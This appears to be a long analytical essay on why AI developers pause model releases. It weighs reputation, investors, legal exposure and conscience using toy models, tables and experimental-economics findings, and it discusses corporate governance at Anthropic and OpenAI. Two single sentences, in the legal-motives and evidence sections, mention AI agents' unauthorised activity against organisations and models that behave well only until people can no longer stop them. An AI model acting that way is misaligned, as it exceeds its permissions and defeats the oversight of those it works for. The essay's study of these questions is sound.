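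No pause of known length has been long enough to change the race much. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months and its rivals kept going at full speed, a six-week pause would use up almost half of that lead. OpenAI's 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of a lead that size. Amodei puts the gap to Chinese developers at up to a year, so neither delay would let them overtake.

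The delays are far shorter than the models imply they should be. A six-week delay is less than 3% of the 51 months that Gan's common rule would add to the dangerous period.

### Why one pause fits several motives

Anthropic's November delay could have had several motives at once, including reputation. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Amodei's account of the company's strategy also relies on reputation. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the firms they rejected, which makes those firms more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top", as he calls it, works through rivals' self-interest even if Anthropic's motive is concern for the public.

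Developers may also be trying to reassure investors. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it listed on 19 November. If a break-in just before the sale had lowered the price by a tenth, the company would have raised about $8 billion less. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list, so each had a reason to avoid scandal that year.

But a firm selling shares also wants to show fast growth, so a pending sale can explain either speed or caution. Amodei says only that the decision to delay was recent, so the public doesn't know whether Anthropic made it before or after the listing.

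Anthropic's shares rose 8% after the announcement, a gain of roughly $100 billion given the company's value of around $1.3 trillion at about that time, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The gain is weak evidence of the company's motive, because Amodei may not have expected it, and he published his plan for legislation in the same essay.

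Firms also have legal reasons to pause, which apply more to OpenAI's summer decisions than to Anthropic's winter one. Since July OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. A prompt pause would help the company argue that it had taken care. In July members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require firms to be able to shut down or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Developers that can show they already stop when something goes wrong have a better case against stricter laws.

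Conscience could lead to the same decisions. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. No public accident or pending share listing had forced the delay, and OpenAI released ChatGPT before Claude was on sale. This is the best evidence for a motive beyond profit, but it rests on Amodei's word, and he has an interest in telling the story. A young firm may also fear that a bad first product would ruin it.

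One short pause therefore reveals little about a firm's motives. Suppose an observer thinks a firm is equally likely to care only about profit or to have a conscience as well. If a profit-only firm would make a six-week delay with 40% probability and a firm with a conscience would do so with 80% probability, seeing the delay raises the probability of a conscience only from 50% to 67%. Decisions that cost the firm more are stronger evidence of its motives. If the firm instead stopped for a year while a rival took its customers, and the probabilities were 2% and 20%, the probability of a conscience would rise to 91%.

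Internal documents would show what costs a firm expected, whether its lawyers or bankers asked for the pause, and whether managers chose it before they knew that the public would find out. Reputation would be a less likely motive if the firm never advertised its restraint, or if it also did safety work that customers and investors cannot see, such as research on models that behave well only until people can no longer stop them.

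Comparing firms in different positions would also help. If pending share sales drive restraint, companies would become less careful after selling their shares, and firms with no planned sale would have paused less. If legal exposure drives it, companies would stop activities that injure identifiable victims but continue those that add to a risk everyone shares. So far the pauses have mostly followed break-ins with identifiable victims, but Anthropic's November delay also covers alignment, where the worst failures would not be limited to a few victims.

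Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. If a rival were then selling a stronger model and Anthropic's shares were falling, a longer delay would be hard to explain as an effort to protect its reputation or please investors. Managers might still delay out of fear for their own lives, which is also self-interest. Distinguishing that fear from conscience would require a case in which a firm gave up a great deal to prevent harm that could never reach its own staff, customers or shareholders.

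## What ethical motives add, and where they fail

A firm with a conscience counts some of the harm that would fall on other people. Take the earlier firm, worth $1 trillion, that could cause a $20 trillion disaster, and let it give other people's losses a weight w, from 0 if it ignores them to 1 if it treats them like its own. It then acts as if a disaster would cost it 1 + 19w trillion dollars, which comes to $2.9 trillion when w is 0.1. The table gives the results, with money in billions of dollars:

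| Weight on other people's losses | Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0.2% | 5.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.17% | 5.2 | 37.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.07% | 6.0 | 19.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 0.02% | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 9.3 | 11.2 |

A weight of 0.1 means that the firm would give up ten cents to save a stranger a dollar. This costs the firm about $0.8 billion and saves the world $24 billion, three quarters of what the world could gain if the firm spent the socially optimal amount. Raising the weight further adds less, because the firm has already bought the cheapest reductions in risk. If safety spending reduced risk more slowly, as in the second formula above, the same weight would achieve a little over three fifths of the possible gain.

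Concern for others makes an even bigger difference to the risk of extinction. Founders who feared only for their own lives would leave a risk 4,000 times the social optimum. A firm that put a weight of 0.1 on the lives of 8 billion strangers would spend $16.6 billion on safety, compared with an optimum of about $21 billion, and leave ten times the optimal risk.

Rivals make it more expensive to act on such concern. In the earlier race, each billion dollars of safety work also cost the firm $1 billion in expected winnings, or $4 billion if the race was fiercer. These are the firm's choices in each case:

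| Weight on other people's losses | No rival | Mild race | Fierce race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.2 billion, 0.2% risk | $1.8 billion, 0.4% risk | Nothing, 1% risk |
| 0.1 | $5.3 billion, 0.07% risk | $4.0 billion, 0.14% risk | $2.1 billion, 0.34% risk |
| 0.5 | $7.9 billion, 0.02% risk | $6.5 billion, 0.04% risk | $4.7 billion, 0.1% risk |

In the fierce race, a firm with a weight of 0.1 spends less than a selfish firm without rivals would.

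These figures assume that competition leaves the firm's concern for others unchanged. Adam Smith thought that markets civilised people, while Karl Marx expected them to make people dishonest. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked independent research teams to design online experiments, each with a competitive and a non-competitive version, and ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. Competition made people behave slightly less morally, by about 0.09 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen participant from the competitive version would behave worse than one from the non-competitive version about 52% of the time. The effect varied a great deal between designs, and in one of them competition clearly improved behaviour. The stakes were far smaller than in AI development, but the result suggests that competition does more damage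 by increasing what firms lose when they act on their concern for others than by weakening that concern.

A little concern for others can achieve much more when rivals can watch and respond to each other. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms facing a 1% annual chance of disaster raced because racing together was worth 0.43 to each and pacing together only 0.40. If each firm initially earns $10 billion a year, it would prefer pacing together once it counted an additional loss of about $115 billion from a disaster, or 0.6% of a $20 trillion loss. A weight that small would barely change the budget of a firm without rivals, but it could move two firms from racing to pacing. If the danger were a third as high, they would need a weight of about 3.5%.

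### People who cooperate if others do

Experiments with strangers give a rough idea of how common such concern is. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, put 44 Zurich students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put into a common project paid every member 0.4 tokens, so the giver lost a net 0.6 and the group received 1.6. The students played only once, so they had no reputation to protect. Each wrote down how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, and one randomly chosen member of each group had to follow their answers.

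Of the 44 students, 13 said they would give nothing regardless of what the others gave, as a selfish person would. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more, though most of them gave somewhat less than the others' average. Another six increased their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens, and then cut back. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications, covering more than 7,000 individual observations, and found much the same pattern. People who gave generously regardless of what others did were very rare.

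Some of the conditional cooperators may have misunderstood the game. When researchers had people play it with computers, so that nobody else could benefit, about half still cooperated conditionally. But the behaviour also appears outside the laboratory, as in a field experiment on charitable giving where people gave more on average when they learned that many others had.

Conditional cooperation is fragile. Suppose one member of a group of four never gives, and the other three each give the average of what the rest gave in the last round. If the three start by giving 12 tokens each, they give 8 in the next round, then 5.3, then 3.6. After five rounds they give less than 2. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that selfish players and the tendency to give slightly less than others explain why contributions fall in almost every repeated game of this kind.

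If four of five developers each matched the average restraint of the other four, and the fifth never held back, the group's restraint would fall by a quarter each round. Altman's offer to slow down alongside other laboratories is what a conditional cooperator would say, but a selfish player in a coordination game would also say it.

### When a fine displaces a duty

Governments can deal with free-riders by fining them, but a fine can weaken the motives of people who were already behaving well. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents who arrived late kept a teacher waiting. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six centres began to charge 10 shekels, less than $3, per child when parents were at least ten minutes late. Average weekly late arrivals at these centres rose from 8 to 16. When the centres dropped the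 fine after twelve weeks, the average rose to 19. At the four centres that never had a fine, it stayed between 8 and 10.

One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. They had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and now they had reason to think a small charge was the worst of it. The economist Samuel Bowles prefers another explanation in *The Moral Economy* (2016). According to Kranton's review of the book, *The Devil Is in the Details* (2019), he thinks the fine undermined parents' sense of obligation to the teachers and turned lateness into something they could buy.

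Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) found the same pattern in their follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, which tracked individual families at ten centres. The fine had the largest effect on families who were already late most often. Others have not been able to reproduce the effect. When researchers described the day-care situation in an online survey, respondents said that a fine would make them late less often and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. The survey is weaker evidence than what parents actually did, but it gives reason to doubt that the effect is general.

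Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, review fifty experiments and find that incentives often reduce people's willingness to act for others, an effect called crowding out. They also report that Boston firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432, in the year after their department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit. The opposite effect, crowding in, is less common. Kranton reports that plastic bag use in Ireland fell by 94% within two weeks of the introduction of a small tax in 2002. Bowles concludes that policies should combine incentives with moral messages, while Kranton thinks economists must study local norms and institutions to learn how.

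Crowding out would matter for AI only if a law displaced more safety than it added. Suppose the government made the firm that gives outsiders a weight of 0.1 buy $1 trillion of insurance, at a price that reflected its safety. Its managers might decide that paying the premium fulfilled their duty to outsiders, and stop giving them any weight. The firm would then act as if it had $2 trillion to lose, spend $4.6 billion on safety and leave a 0.1% risk, compared with 0.07% when it had no insurance but its managers still gave outsiders weight. If the law required more than $1.9 trillion of cover, it would make the firm safer even if the managers stopped giving outsiders any weight.

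A legal minimum could also discourage developers that would have done more. In a recent experiment that rewarded people for donating up to a fixed amount, those who would otherwise have given more than that amount gave 13% less. But IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* concludes that well-designed incentives can increase prosocial behaviour without undue crowding out. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also found crowding in when members of a group paid to fine free-riders themselves, which fits the earlier finding that groups did best when they voted for their own penalties. Developers might therefore respond better to rules they helped write, although such rules might protect outsiders less.

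A little concern for others also makes people more likely to vote for such laws. The measures that Shulman and Thornley propose would leave each American about $750 better off over a decade. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) estimated in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* that the average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. At those odds, if only one candidate would adopt the measures, a vote for that candidate is worth about a thousandth of a cent to a selfish citizen. A citizen who valued the gains of each of 330 million others at a tenth of their own would value the same vote at about $400, which would justify spending an hour to vote and perhaps doing some reading beforehand.

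### Treaties without sacrifice

Climate ethics has a long-running dispute over how much governments can be expected to do for foreigners and later generations. The law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach argued in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) that a treaty must leave every state that joins better off by its own judgment, a principle they call International Paretianism. In *International Paretianism* (2013), they defended it as a condition for getting a treaty at all, and accepted that it rules out nearly all the major proposals, including those that would make countries pay for past wrongs.

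Suppose a rich country could cut its emissions at a cost of $100 billion, and the cuts would bring it $40 billion in benefits and poor countries $90 billion. The cuts are worth making, but the rich country would lose $60 billion unless the poor countries paid it that much. Without payment, it would make the cuts only if it valued a dollar of the poor countries' gains at least two thirds as much as a dollar of its own. A treaty that satisfied the principle could therefore require the victims to pay the polluter.

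In *Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty*, Lefkowitz defends the principle as rational for states whose people have extremely limited altruism towards foreigners, and answers the objection that poor states would reject such payments as unjust. Applied to AI, the principle could require countries without frontier developers to pay the United States and China to slow down. But a global catastrophe would also kill American and Chinese citizens, so a treaty between the two powers could benefit both without payments from anyone else.

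In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome argues that the present generation could cut emissions without a sacrifice. Suppose the cuts cost people now $100 billion and would be worth $300 billion to later people. The present generation can recover its $100 billion by investing that much less in roads, factories and other things that later people would inherit. If those investments would have grown to $200 billion, later people lose $200 billion and gain $300 billion, and nobody is worse off. Broome thinks it would be better still if people now bore the cost, since they cause the harm. He recommends the version without sacrifice because politicians might agree to it.

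Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, argues in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011) that each generation can enjoy the benefits of pollution and leave the harm to its successors, who can't bargain or retaliate. A treaty that serves every present state's interests could therefore come at the expense of everyone born later. In a 2017 article, Gardiner compared proposals like Broome's to an extortion racket, since the living would in effect ask later generations to pay for not being harmed. Later generations cannot refuse, and the living could keep demanding more. Broome can accept that this arrangement is unjust and still maintain that it is better than continuing to pollute.

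Broome's method could pay for some AI safety work. A government could borrow to fund research, and the survivors would inherit both the debt and the benefits. The method would not work for a long delay to advanced AI, because some of the harm would fall on people who died before the new medicines arrived, and no later generation could compensate them.

### People who do not exist yet

Future people cannot buy a product, sue, vote or lobby, so they affect today's decisions only if somebody alive cares about them. Parents and grandparents do care, but usually about a few people in the next century. Policies that protect the living also protect later generations by accident. In the earlier calculations, the interests of the living were enough to justify much of the safety spending, but not long delays to AI.

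People can care about future generations because of the harm they would inherit or because of the value of their existing at all. Gardiner's argument gives the first reason, so it applies to an AI disaster that leaves survivors in a ruined or oppressive society. If everyone died, no later generation would inherit anything, so the moral case against extinction, beyond the deaths themselves, must appeal to the value of lives that would never begin. Shulman and Thornley note that many people reject the premise that the absence of those lives would be an overwhelming moral loss. They advise people who accept it to commit themselves in politics to the policies that cost-benefit analysis supports, since these would help both the living and the long-term future.

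### Conscience written into a company

The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI tried to design companies that would serve the public even when it cost their investors money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue directors who neglect that purpose, so the law lets directors act on ethical motives without requiring them to.

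Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trust has five trustees with no financial stake, who hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees named their first director in 2024. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In the worked example, the trust would work by appointing directors with a higher weight w, who would still have to pay for computing power and keep customers.

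OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. Four years later it set up a commercial arm, which the non-profit's board controlled and which capped investors' returns. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

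The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but staff and investors could leave and take the company's value with them. Some employees trusted Altman's judgement, and many also owned shares they were about to sell at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board never said it had acted because of a particular danger, so the episode doesn't show how employees would respond to a clear safety warning.

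When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model. But the foundation's stake also gives it a financial reason to avoid delays, which Anthropic's trustees don't have. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by $40 billion, the foundation would lose more than $10 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work.

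### Staff who resign or speak out

Employees can act on their conscience even if they don't control the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and declined to sign a promise never to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on such agreements, OpenAI dropped them and let former employees keep their shares. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking developers to let staff warn the public about risks. California's frontier-AI law now protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger.

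Kokotajlo's decision is strong evidence of an ethical motive because he expected to lose so much by it. The 1,386 employees who signed the statement of July 2026 each risked less, since a firm could hardly punish so many people at once. But a large group has more influence than one person over a company that needs its skills.

Resignation can have unintended effects. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. They took experienced researchers with them and created another frontier developer, which gave OpenAI both more competition and an example to follow. A researcher who leaves without starting a rival still gives up influence within the firm. If the replacement is nine tenths as productive, the firm loses only a tenth of one person's work, but it also loses someone who would have argued for caution.

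The same problem affects whole companies. Suppose scrupulous firms do half of all AI development and grow by 20% a year, while the other firms grow by 50%. The scrupulous firms' share would fall to 25% after five years and to 10% after ten. Their restraint would then protect very little, and governments and customers would increasingly deal with the other firms.

Rivals seldom fully replace a careful firm that holds back, though, because experienced researchers are scarce and taking over a market requires time and money. The firm's restraint can also persuade conditional cooperators to hold back, and a firm known to care about others is easier to trust in a coordination game. None of this helps if the remaining rivals are purely selfish and the danger is too low to deter them.

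### When conscience speeds up the race

A developer may race because it cares about the public and thinks its rivals would do more harm. In Tan's race, a player that thought its own system safer than its rival's was $0.8 trillion better off deploying first, even if its system had no economic value. If the player also cared about harm to others, and so counted a disaster as a loss of $20 trillion instead of $10 trillion, that advantage rose to $1.8 trillion. Two conscientious players could each believe their own system was safer, and at least one would be wrong.

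Moral disapproval of a rival has the same effect that enmity has in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A team that thinks a rival would misuse powerful AI may see the rival's success as being as bad as a disaster, and may cut its own safety precautions to win, even if it has no interest in money.

A developer that trusts itself more than its rivals is sometimes right. If a rival would otherwise certainly deploy a system with a 30% chance of disaster, going first with a system that has a 20% chance makes everyone safer. A developer can support its claim to be safer by letting outsiders compare the systems, or by offering to stop if its rivals do. OpenAI made a similar offer in 2018 when it promised to assist a safety-conscious project that was close to success, since a developer that wanted only a safe outcome would not mind who achieved it.

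People can also be mistaken about their own motives. Managers whose fortune depends on a release have a motive to believe that the risk is small, and may sincerely believe it. Gardiner warns of a similar temptation in climate policy, where people who benefit from delay are drawn to arguments that excuse it. Underestimating the risk can offset a great deal of ethical concern. If the firm with a weight of 0.1 believed the danger was a tenth of its true size, it would spend only $0.7 billion and leave a risk of about 0.7%. A selfish firm that estimated the danger correctly would leave 0.2%. Even a firm that counted everyone's losses in full would leave 0.1%, ten times the social optimum, if it made the same mistake.

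Selfish managers are just as prone to wishful thinking, so it is no reason to prefer them. But concern for others gives managers a reason to distrust their own estimates of the danger, because the people an error would harm have no say in the decision. A conscientious developer could let evaluators who own no shares in the company estimate the danger, and agree in advance to delay a release if they judged the danger too high.
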